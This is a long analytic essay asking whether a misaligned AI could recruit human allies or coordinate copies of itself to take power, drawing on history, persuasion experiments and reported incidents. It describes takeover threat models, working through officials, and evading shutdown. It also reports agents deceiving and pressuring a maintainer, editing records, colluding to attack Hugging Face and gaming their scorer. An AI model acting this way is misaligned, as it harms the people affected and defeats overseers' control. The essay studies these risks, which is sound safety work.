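The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of a ruler's essential supporters, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was nearly every citizen, because almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. Saddam Hussein held elections in which every Iraqi adult could vote, but he stayed in power through the Republican Guard and his own clan.

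A ruler keeps his coalition loyal with public goods, such as security and schools, which everyone enjoys, and private goods, such as the chance to take bribes or break the law, which only supporters receive. The size of the coalition determines which is cheaper. A billion dollars gives 1,000 supporters a million dollars each, but it gives ten million supporters only a hundred dollars each, so a ruler with the larger coalition would do better to spend it on roads. A ruler with a small coalition can therefore impoverish his country and stay in office.

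Supporters defect when they expect a rival to treat them better. A rival can promise them everything in the treasury, but, as a speaker in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains, he can't credibly promise to keep them after he takes power, because he will want to replace some of them with people he feels closer to. If the coalition has 1,000 members and the selectorate a million, a defector whom the new ruler has no special reason to keep has about a one in 1,000 chance of a place. Even a badly treated supporter may therefore decide that defecting is too risky.

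A simple example shows how much this is worth to a ruler. Suppose his yearly budget would give each supporter $1 million if he kept nothing for himself. A rival offers the full $1 million this year and, almost certainly, nothing afterwards. The ruler offers a smaller sum, *z*, every year. A supporter who values each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's counts all the later payments together as worth 9*z*. If *r* is the chance that the ruler keeps him after this year, he stays loyal when

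*z* + 9*rz* ≥ $1 million, or equivalently *z* ≥ $1 million / (1 + 9*r*).

| Chance that the ruler keeps the supporter | Yearly payment needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $182,000 |
| 10% | $526,000 |
| 0% | $1,000,000 |

(The example leaves out public goods and assumes that a supporter who survives the first year is safe.)

Real supporters do worry about being dropped. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita extend the theory to explain why a new leader has to reward supporters the most to keep them loyal. She takes help from anyone who offers it, then gradually replaces the people she doesn't like or trust. Shared ethnicity or old school ties may decide who stays. Kim Jong-un removed the uncle who had helped bring him to power in North Korea, and six of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers were gone by the end of 1960. Supporters who survive these early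 years can expect to keep their places, so the leader can reward them less.

A misaligned AI would probably be near the bottom of the table. It has no school friends or ethnic group, and its supporters might expect it to replace them with machines as soon as it could. Its developers might shut it down before it paid its supporters. So it would have to pay them nearly everything in advance, and a government could then win them back by offering a reward for informers.

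But the theory also weakens the objection. In it, supporters stay because they gain more by staying than by leaving, and they need not resemble the ruler or think that he deserves to rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors give the example of King Leopold II of Belgium, whose small coalition in the Congo was a private army called the Force Publique. Leopold never visited the Congo and ruled it by correspondence. Most of his soldiers there were Africans who shared neither a language nor a religion with him, and many historians think that millions of people died under his regime. Still, other governments recognized him as the Congo's sovereign, and European officers trusted him to pay their salaries. An AI would have to obtain both that recognition and that trust.

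### Alice in the Stone Age

Katja Grace addresses the objection by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. Bob's advantage comes from other people rather than from his own intelligence. Many generations discovered and passed on the knowledge he relies on, and banks, communications and other systems let huge numbers of strangers coordinate.

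Intelligence doesn't seem to be a huge advantage within one society either. Modern geniuses live much like everyone else, and Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI with only human intelligence, and none of society's other benefits, to do much better than Alice.

An AI could easily get some of those benefits. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting knowledge from what humanity has written down. Some knowledge is harder to get from writing, because people learn it from colleagues or inherit it in the form of a working factory. But Bob's power also depends on his role, relationships and rights, such as whether he has a job, whether people listen to him, and whether he is a citizen or the president. People may decline to give these things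 to AI. If an AI's owners collect the money it earns, it can work for years without becoming richer. People also have reason to prefer a human or a simpler tool for important jobs while they can't check what an AI values.

Grace was writing about AI at or above human level, so her argument should apply more strongly to a subhuman AI. But it also supports a premise of the argument from dangerous humans. If Bob's power comes mostly from his situation, then someone much less able than Alice can have far more power than she had, and a subhuman AI in Bob's situation could have that power too.

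An AI could get some of the help Bob gets without anyone deciding to grant it rights, because most of the strangers who help Bob don't know him. The company that ships his furniture checks that his card works, and an agent with access to a card can place the same order. Many people will help in this way, but they usually stop if Bob asks for something obviously dangerous or if they learn what he wants it for. A leader has a smaller group of followers who keep helping after they know the purpose. An AI would find that kind of help much harder to get.

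### Outsiders who found allies

The history of conquest gives some evidence about whether leaders need to resemble the people who fight for them. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk that recaps his earlier posts, Daniel Kokotajlo criticizes one model of military takeover as too simple. In that model, anyone who wants to take over the world needs more power than everyone else combined, and so must either start out like a major country or grow much faster than the rest of the world.

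Kokotajlo's counterexamples are three small groups of Europeans who took over large societies in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in Peru in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo read more history after writing the posts, and his overall opinion didn't change.

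Some critics attribute these conquests to disease, which surely helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor who was leading the resistance. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca ruler a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne. But disease also killed Cortés's local allies, and it doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

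The reply about allies is more damaging. About 98 percent of Cortés's army came from Mexico's indigenous peoples. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, who were old enemies of the Aztecs and had fought the Spanish before joining them. Arguably, a coalition of Mexican states overthrew the Aztecs with some Spanish help. Much of the evidence also comes from the conquerors, and Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Such writers probably gave their allies too little credit.

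So the conquests are poor evidence that a tiny group can defeat an empire alone, but good evidence that it can find allies among people with whom it shares very little. Cortés at first needed two interpreters to speak to the Tlaxcalans, one to translate Spanish into Maya and another to translate Maya into Nahuatl. He had a different religion and came from a country they had never heard of, but they had a common enemy. Pizarro likewise found support among peoples the Incas had conquered and among the losers of the civil war. At Goa, a Hindu captain named Timoji urged Albuquerque to attack the city's Muslim ruler and supplied men to help.

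The Spanish also lacked legitimacy, so they relied on the legitimacy of native rulers. Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him. Pizarro did the same with his captive and later installed an emperor of his own choosing. Arendt says that foreign occupiers quickly look for local people to govern on their behalf. A misaligned AI might similarly work through a human politician or manager, whose followers would not need to consider the AI legitimate or even know about it.

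The comparison has limits. Cortés could fight beside his allies, exchange gifts with their rulers and show them horses and steel weapons that they couldn't get elsewhere. He had normal human abilities and judged his opponents well. The Tlaxcalans already had an army and were at war, and they probably thought they were using him. These cases are also famous successes, whereas Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive.

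The Tlaxcalans also sided with one group of humans against another. People might be much less willing to side with a machine, especially if they knew that its aims threatened everyone. But Cortés's allies didn't know that the Spanish would rule all of Mexico for three centuries. They joined him for their own reasons, and he only needed their goals to overlap with his for two years.

### How many willing people does a catastrophe take?

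Some catastrophes needed far more willing participants than others. A willing participant here is anyone who knowingly helped with the violence, whether out of conviction, for pay or under pressure.

| Harm | Deaths | Willing participants | Deaths per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City bombing | 168 | 2 | 84 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | Perhaps 30 to 50 | 60 to 100 |
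| Taiping war | At least 20 million | At least 500,000 rebels | About 40 |
| Murder of Europe's Jews | About 6 million | At least 200,000 | About 30 |

The participant numbers are rough. The range for the September 11 attacks is the 19 hijackers plus a guess at the number of planners, trainers and financiers. The figure for the Taiping Rebellion is one estimate of the rebels' strength in 1852, and it leaves out the government's soldiers, who did much of the killing. Historians' lowest estimates for the Holocaust are about 200,000 German and Austrian participants, and many people in occupied countries also took part.

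Even so, the last column varies surprisingly little. The Taiping war killed more than 100,000 times as many people as the Oklahoma City bombing, but deaths per participant differ by only about a factor of two. In these cases, death tolls were higher mainly because more people helped. Four cases are too few to establish a law, and famine and disease caused most of the Taiping deaths. But the pattern fits La Boétie's and Arendt's arguments.

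The objection that an AI would lack allies is fairly weak for an attack that kills thousands. If one adult in a million would knowingly help with mass murder, there are about 6,000 such people in the world, and a plot like al-Qaeda's needs fewer than 50. But it is hard to find competent recruits without also contacting an informer, and police foil most plots. A misaligned AI would face the same difficulty and would have less to offer than bin Laden, who could promise recruits paradise and a place among friends.

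The objection is much stronger for a war or genocide that kills millions. Nobody has recruited 200,000 killers one at a time. Hitler got most of his killers by taking over a state whose police and officials already followed orders, and Hong's movement grew because a crisis drove people to it. A subhuman AI that started with no position would have to do something comparable while people were trying to switch it off. But if an AI already drafted a ministry's orders, officials might obey them out of loyalty to the minister.

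Weapons can also change the ratio. In August 1945, an aircraft with a crew of twelve dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima and killed at least 70,000 people, or nearly 6,000 for each man on board. That was possible only because, as Grace notes in another context, a hundred thousand people had worked for several years to build such weapons. Most of them didn't know what they were making. Once the bomb existed, using it didn't require their consent, only a short chain of command and one crew. States guard such weapons more closely than almost anything else, and the twelve men flew because they trusted the government that sent them.

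## Could a misaligned AI get people to help it?

Most of the people who built the Hiroshima bomb did not know what their work was for. A misaligned AI could use unwitting helpers like these as well as followers, though the unwitting helpers would probably stop once they learned the AI's aims.

People might help an AI for at least five reasons.

| Reason | Follower or unwitting helper? | How soon he would probably stop or report it |
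|---|---|---|
| Pay | Usually an unwitting helper, but a follower if he knows the aim and takes the money anyway | When the job looks dangerous or the money stops, though someone who has broken the law may keep quiet |
| Deception | Unwitting helper | As soon as he sees through it |
| Persuasion | A follower only if the AI has told him its real aim | Within months, unless someone keeps renewing the argument |
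| Attachment | Usually an unwitting helper, who cares about the AI and not its aim | Slowly, because he may explain away warning signs |
| Shared aim | Follower | When his aims and the AI's come apart |

The last column is partly guesswork, because researchers have studied some of these reasons much more than others. People can move between categories. For example, a courier who learns what he is carrying and keeps delivering it becomes a follower.

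### Can AI out-persuade experts?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four experiments. In the first three, paid volunteers rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

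| Persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 online survey workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI beat the debaters even though they had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They did not clearly improve after coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

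The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. An AI may therefore be persuasive without understanding people especially well, which makes poor social judgement less of a handicap than one might expect. (These were hardly unskilled models, though, since even the slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters.)

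In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

### From a donation to loyalty

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

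Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a small thing to ask. The person makes one decision about money they didn't have an hour earlier, and the donation goes to a respectable charity. A follower has to keep deciding to help, often sacrificing more over time, while his friends or the police give him reasons to stop. If he has a 95 percent chance of staying each week, his chance of staying for the 130 weeks that al-Qaeda's plot took is 0.95^130, or about 0.1 percent. With a 99 percent chance each week, it is still only 27 percent.

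An AI could keep talking to him, but nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Sects depend on this kind of repetition, and a persuasive first conversation would at most let an AI begin it.

The experiments also don't show whether people would knowingly side with an AI, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to one. Earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. But labelling an argument for lower taxes as AI-generated is very different from warning people that the AI has dangerous aims of its own.

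### Attachment to chatbots

If friendship usually comes before belief, as it did among the early Moonies, people's attachment to chatbots may matter more than an AI's skill in debate. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many people had talked to every day. Some users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and OpenAI restored the model within days, partly because they protested. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite new protests.

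So people will act to keep an AI running, which might well serve a misaligned AI's goals. But these users were paying customers who wanted the model for themselves, and complaining to a company involves very little effort or risk. Their campaign is weak evidence that they would have lied or broken the law for GPT-4o, and there is no good evidence that the model organized it.

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users whose chatbots had taken on personas that claimed to be conscious, often with mystical ideas about spirals. The users posted the personas' writings online on their behalf, set up forums and websites for them, and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some users campaigned for AI rights, and others published texts in the hope that developers would train future models on them.

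Lopez found these cases by searching Reddit by hand, through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts. She recorded 115 and guesses that the total is between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. The upper end of her guess is comparable to the size of Hong Xiuquan's sect just before it went to war, when it had between 10,000 and 30,000 members. But Hong's converts lived near one another and had common leaders and enemies, while the users Lopez found were scattered across the internet, with many separate personas and no joint plan.

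Lopez's method can show that such people exist, but not how common they are, because it has no comparison group and misses everyone who doesn't post in public. She also had few full records of how the conversations began. One commenter on her post argues that the chatbot only amplifies its user's ideas, which would mean the user is leading. Another objects that she says too little about what the users believed and why they posted. Lopez replied that she didn't want to psychoanalyse strangers or draw hostile attention to them, and that she thinks many acted out of both altruism and an inflated sense of importance that the AI had encouraged.

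There is little independent confirmation. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* seems to describe the same search. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that people have so far mostly used the parasite comparison to describe the phenomenon, without predicting anything from it.

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, then a sudden increase around the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o. Activity fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model, and many users began to return to their old interests. Others had already left, most often after the chatbot told a lie too blatant to ignore. One commenter on the post described an episode that lasted from April to late June. Attachment can therefore keep someone working for months, longer than it took for most of the effect of a single conversation to fade. But a company can apparently disperse much of the group by withdrawing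 the model they are attached to.

### People who work for pay

Some AI agents can already hire people. In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can pay people to do physical tasks. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer when the supply was running low.

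In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings that were public on the site on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine listings had come in through channels designed for software, although a person could have used them too. The site's records labelled nearly every employer as human, including the employers behind all 99 of these, so workers had no reliable way to know whether they were working for an AI.

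The typical listing had 29 applications, and all the listings together had more than 50,000. Little work seems to have followed, since only 37 listings were complete and 35 of those showed no worker as hired. A reporter who spent two days looking for work on the site earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The study looked at the website at one point in time, when it was less than a month old, so it is better evidence that people will answer such advertisements than of what agents can get done.

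Simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings as likely abuse, such as account fraud or impersonation, with one false alarm. People posted many of these themselves, and earlier studies found that about 30 percent of jobs on an ordinary freelancing site involved similar abuse. An AI that wanted such work done would be one more anonymous customer in an existing market, but it would still need money it could spend without its owner noticing.

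So far, AI agents have depended on companies run by people to employ workers for longer periods. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their wages (Fortune, 2026). People at the company signed the lease, and Luna sometimes struggled with permits, according to a co-founder quoted in SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

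Luna was also a lenient boss. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna gave one worker warnings and extra training for months, and recommended dismissal only after someone reminded it of its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The workers followed Luna's instructions because a company had put it in charge, much as soldiers obey an officer they didn't choose. If Luna had asked them to do something criminal, they could have called the company.

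### Deception and pressure

The clearest known attempt by an AI agent to deceive a person into helping it happened during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the abilities and risks of advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

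In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused any harm.

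The maintainer would have been an unwitting helper. The agent needed only one approval from him, and he didn't have to like the agent, believe in it or keep a secret. The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and nothing suggests that it wanted power. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules.

AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters and given them open internet access, so the case is poor evidence about how often this happens with publicly available models. It is also unclear to what extent the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

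One refusal doesn't show that people are hard to deceive. Maintainers are used to checking strangers' code, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. If each maintainer had a 1 in 50 chance of approving the change, independently of the others, an agent that tried 100 of them would have an 87 percent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.98^100). Repeated attempts also create more chances for someone to raise the alarm, but AISI discovered this agent through unusual network traffic, three days after the activity began. A person who sees through a deception may refuse to help but not know whom to warn.

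### People who share the aim

Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit human allies, and the most dependable would be people who already want something similar to what the AI wants. Asahara's inner circle worked on weapons for years because its members shared his beliefs. Among the people Lopez describes, the campaigners for AI rights come closest to being such allies, but they mostly argue openly for legal protection for AI, which is very different from wanting an AI to seize power. Many thoughtful people take their cause seriously.

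Finding people who would accept a catastrophic aim is risky for an AI, because it has to reveal something of the aim to learn whether they agree. Suppose one person in 100 would agree, and one in 1,000 of the others would report the approach. To find ten followers, the AI would have to approach about 1,000 people. The chance that none of the 990 who refused would report it is 0.999^990, or about 37 percent. If one in 100 would report it instead, the chance falls to about 0.005 percent. An AI could improve its odds by looking, as extremist groups do, in places where people already express such views, although the police look there too.

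### Which harms need followers?

Unwitting helpers are enough when each person's task looks harmless and the damage comes all at once. The September 11 plot had unwitting helpers, including the flight schools that trained the pilots and the airlines that sold them tickets, but its last step needed 19 men who knew they were attacking people. An AI could do without such men only if a machine it controlled could carry out the last step, or if a person could do so by mistake. A cyberattack that disables hospitals or air traffic control might meet this condition, since an employee could enable it by approving a change he didn't understand.

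An AI couldn't get people to carry out a war or a genocide without their realizing what they were doing, because they can see the killing and have to continue it for months or years. But they don't need to know who is behind their orders. If an AI drafted a minister's orders, police who obeyed the minister would also be helping the AI without knowing it. That could last until someone checked with the minister, so the AI would need a minister who either didn't read what he signed or wanted the same thing.

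Once people are trying to switch an AI off, they already know something is wrong, so the AI would need people who kept helping it after hearing the accusation. A few employees with the right access could be more useful than thousands of admirers. Attachment seems the most likely reason people would keep helping, since someone who loves a chatbot may not believe what its developers say about it.

The objection that an AI would lack allies is therefore still strong if the AI has to lead a violent movement openly. It is weak if the AI only needs people to run a few errands or give a careless approval, or if it already works behind a human official.

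No AI is known to have held a committed group together for its own ends. GPT-4o's defenders were committed, but they wanted to keep a product they loved. The users Lopez described worked on their personas' projects, but it isn't clear that the personas had stable aims, and many of the users drifted away within months. Four AI agents tried to gather 100 people for a story they had written, and 23 came to a single event in San Francisco in June 2025 (AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*).

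Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so if ordinary conversation with an AI easily produced devoted and organized followers, someone would probably have noticed by now. This is only modestly reassuring about a misaligned AI, because few if any of those chatbots were trying to build a movement.

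## Could copies of an AI take the place of followers?

An AI that can't win human followers might still get help from copies of itself. Developers can run many copies of one model at once, and nobody has to pay, befriend or convert a copy. If training gave the model a dangerous aim, every copy would start with it. Copies might therefore do the work that the German state did for Hitler and that Hong Xiuquan's congregation did for him.

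### Hundreds of millions of copies

On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates how large a workforce of AI copies could be. He assumes that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely on a computer. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the developer could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies.

Karnofsky adapts his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such a system would need. He assumes 10^30 FLOP for training (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and 10^14 FLOP per second for running one copy. The training computation could then run

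10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of the model's work, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies for a year, over 100 times as many as there are people in the American armed forces. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, which might increase their number to billions.

The number of copies depends heavily on both assumptions. Karnofsky's training figure is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the computing available in 2036, and his figure for the computing needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. With both of her figures, the same division gives about 3 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his, because such a system would arrive later under them.

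At 2026 prices, the workforce would probably be far smaller. If OpenAI's researchers get 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work for $2,400, eight hours cost roughly $420, and running one agent all year costs about $460,000. A billion dollars would pay for about 2,200 agents for a year. The two OpenAI figures may not describe the same researcher, and a price is not the same as the cost of the computing. Prices will probably fall a long way by 2036, but a misaligned AI in 2026 could not count on having hundreds of millions of agents.

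### If each copy is weaker than a person

The AI copies Karnofsky describes are as capable as skilled people. Weaker copies could make up for their lower ability with greater numbers in work that divides into many separate pieces. For example, 300 million copies that each did a tenth of a person's work would get as much done as 30 million people.

Having more copies helps less with judgement. Suppose 101 copies vote on whether a plan is sound, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each copy is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time, far less often than a single copy. Copies with the same training also tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, a vote adds little to the opinion of one copy.

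Human movements often make up for a leader's weakness by finding someone who doesn't share it, as Hong's did with the organizer Feng Yunshan. A million copies of Hong would all have had his weakness. An AI could cooperate with different models or hire people for what it does badly, but then it would again depend on allies that might not share its aim.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

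*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who might use AI to seize power. The three writers think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to do this. The report points out that even dictators have had to rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI that did their work would remove that check.

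The report describes three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could get exclusive access to the AI most useful for a coup.

If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, no people would be in those jobs to refuse orders. This would matter just as much if a misaligned AI acted for itself as if it acted for a human leader. An AI's own hidden aim would also be about as hard to detect as a secret loyalty to a general, because in either case the system could behave well until it had an opportunity.

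Other parts of the argument depend on a human being in charge. A president can order a ministry to replace its staff with AI, but an AI would have to wait for someone to do that. Exclusive access to an AI system gives power to the people who control it, and those people can also switch it off. Davidson and his co-authors focus on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development. An AI below human level might have been able to draw up lists for Stalin's police from their files, but it couldn't have arrested anyone.

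AI might not need to replace everyone, though. In the earlier example of ten commanders, each joins a coup only if he expects at least five of the other nine to join. If copies of one AI ran five of the ten units and acted together, each of the five remaining human commanders would have the five allies he needed. This assumes that officers would join the winning side even if a machine led it. Many would probably fight instead, unless they thought the AI-run units were following a human general.

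A person who attempted a coup with AI might also give a misaligned AI a chance to take power, by supplying the position it lacked. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to control it. The commenter adds that if the AI then handed him the power, that would be evidence that its developers had succeeded in aligning it.

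### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, copies of an AI model cooperated on a large scale without anyone planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, but on 8 July one that was stuck on its task left a request for help in a system that many agents shared. Others found the message and replied, and agents began using the system as a message board.

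Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and cover the period up to 13 July.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents launched | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
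| Messages and files they sent | Over 70,000 |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person | 3 to 6 |
| Agents that tried to alert a person | None found |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95 percent of them were copies of one unreleased experimental OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

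Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. The number that refused is less clear. METR describes one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that "walked away". Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, so we can't count them as having refused.

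Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the eleven that seemed most important to coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the tests. By 23 July staff had reported that the whole family of experimental models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

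### Why the agents helped each other

The agents mostly wanted the same thing. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. (An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.)

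Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to help the others. In this respect they behaved more like devoted followers than people hired for a job. One coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little computing budget left and persuade them to try risky experiments. Several of these agents crashed or ended their own runs while providing useful information.

The agents were also very unlikely to inform on each other. If each of 1,200 human conspirators had an independent 1 in 100 chance of going to the police, the chance that none would go would be 0.99^1,200, or about 0.0006 percent. But the agents had no obvious way to contact a person, and some that considered it gave that as their reason for doing nothing. Some might have informed on the others if OpenAI had given them a simple way to report problems.

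The agents often cooperated clumsily. They interfered with each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a plan. They also kept to a few limits. When one agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first complied. An AI that needed human helpers would have to be less scrupulous. METR's account may be too favorable to the agents, because METR relied on other AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those readers made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

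Nobody told the agents to cooperate in these tests, but their training had probably encouraged it. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes this behaviour spread to settings where they were supposed to be alone. Unauthorized communication became more common during one of the experimental model's training runs. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in the same kind of test.

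Even rare behaviour can matter when there are many copies, because one agent can start something that others join. If each of 30,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would do it.

### Cooperation without a lasting aim

The incident is much weaker evidence that copies would pursue an aim of their own for years. The test gave the agents their goal, and they spent most of their effort trying to pass it. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face says the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. But they were breaking the rules to get a test score, not to gain power over people.

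Still, the work outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model used material left by earlier agents to regain access to OpenAI's systems. Copies can therefore use shared notes to make up for some of the memory a single agent lacks.

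Goals also spread from one agent to another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. This suggests that an agent with a dangerous aim might be able to enlist others that didn't start with that aim. But the agents in July had similar tasks and cooperated for only a few days, so it is hard to tell whether they would have followed an agent whose aim conflicted with their own.

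Controlled experiments have tested simpler kinds of cooperation. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired copies of a language model at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each copy had a record of only its own recent rounds, but the whole group came to agree on a name without a leader. The reward did, however, give each copy a reason to coordinate.

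In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pool. Telling a model that it was playing against itself changed how much it cooperated, but did not consistently make it more cooperative. So we shouldn't assume that copies will help each other just because they are copies. The copies in July also had compatible goals and training in teamwork.

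### What copies cannot replace

The July agents also showed how copies can share a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI wasn't running that check. The agents were excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether they needed to, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check. They attacked another company partly for that reason, and none of this improved their scores.

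A company can shut down all the copies on its own computers at once, but only if it notices the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI thinks its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

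*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Later copies might be better at hiding, which would make the ability to shut them all down much less useful.

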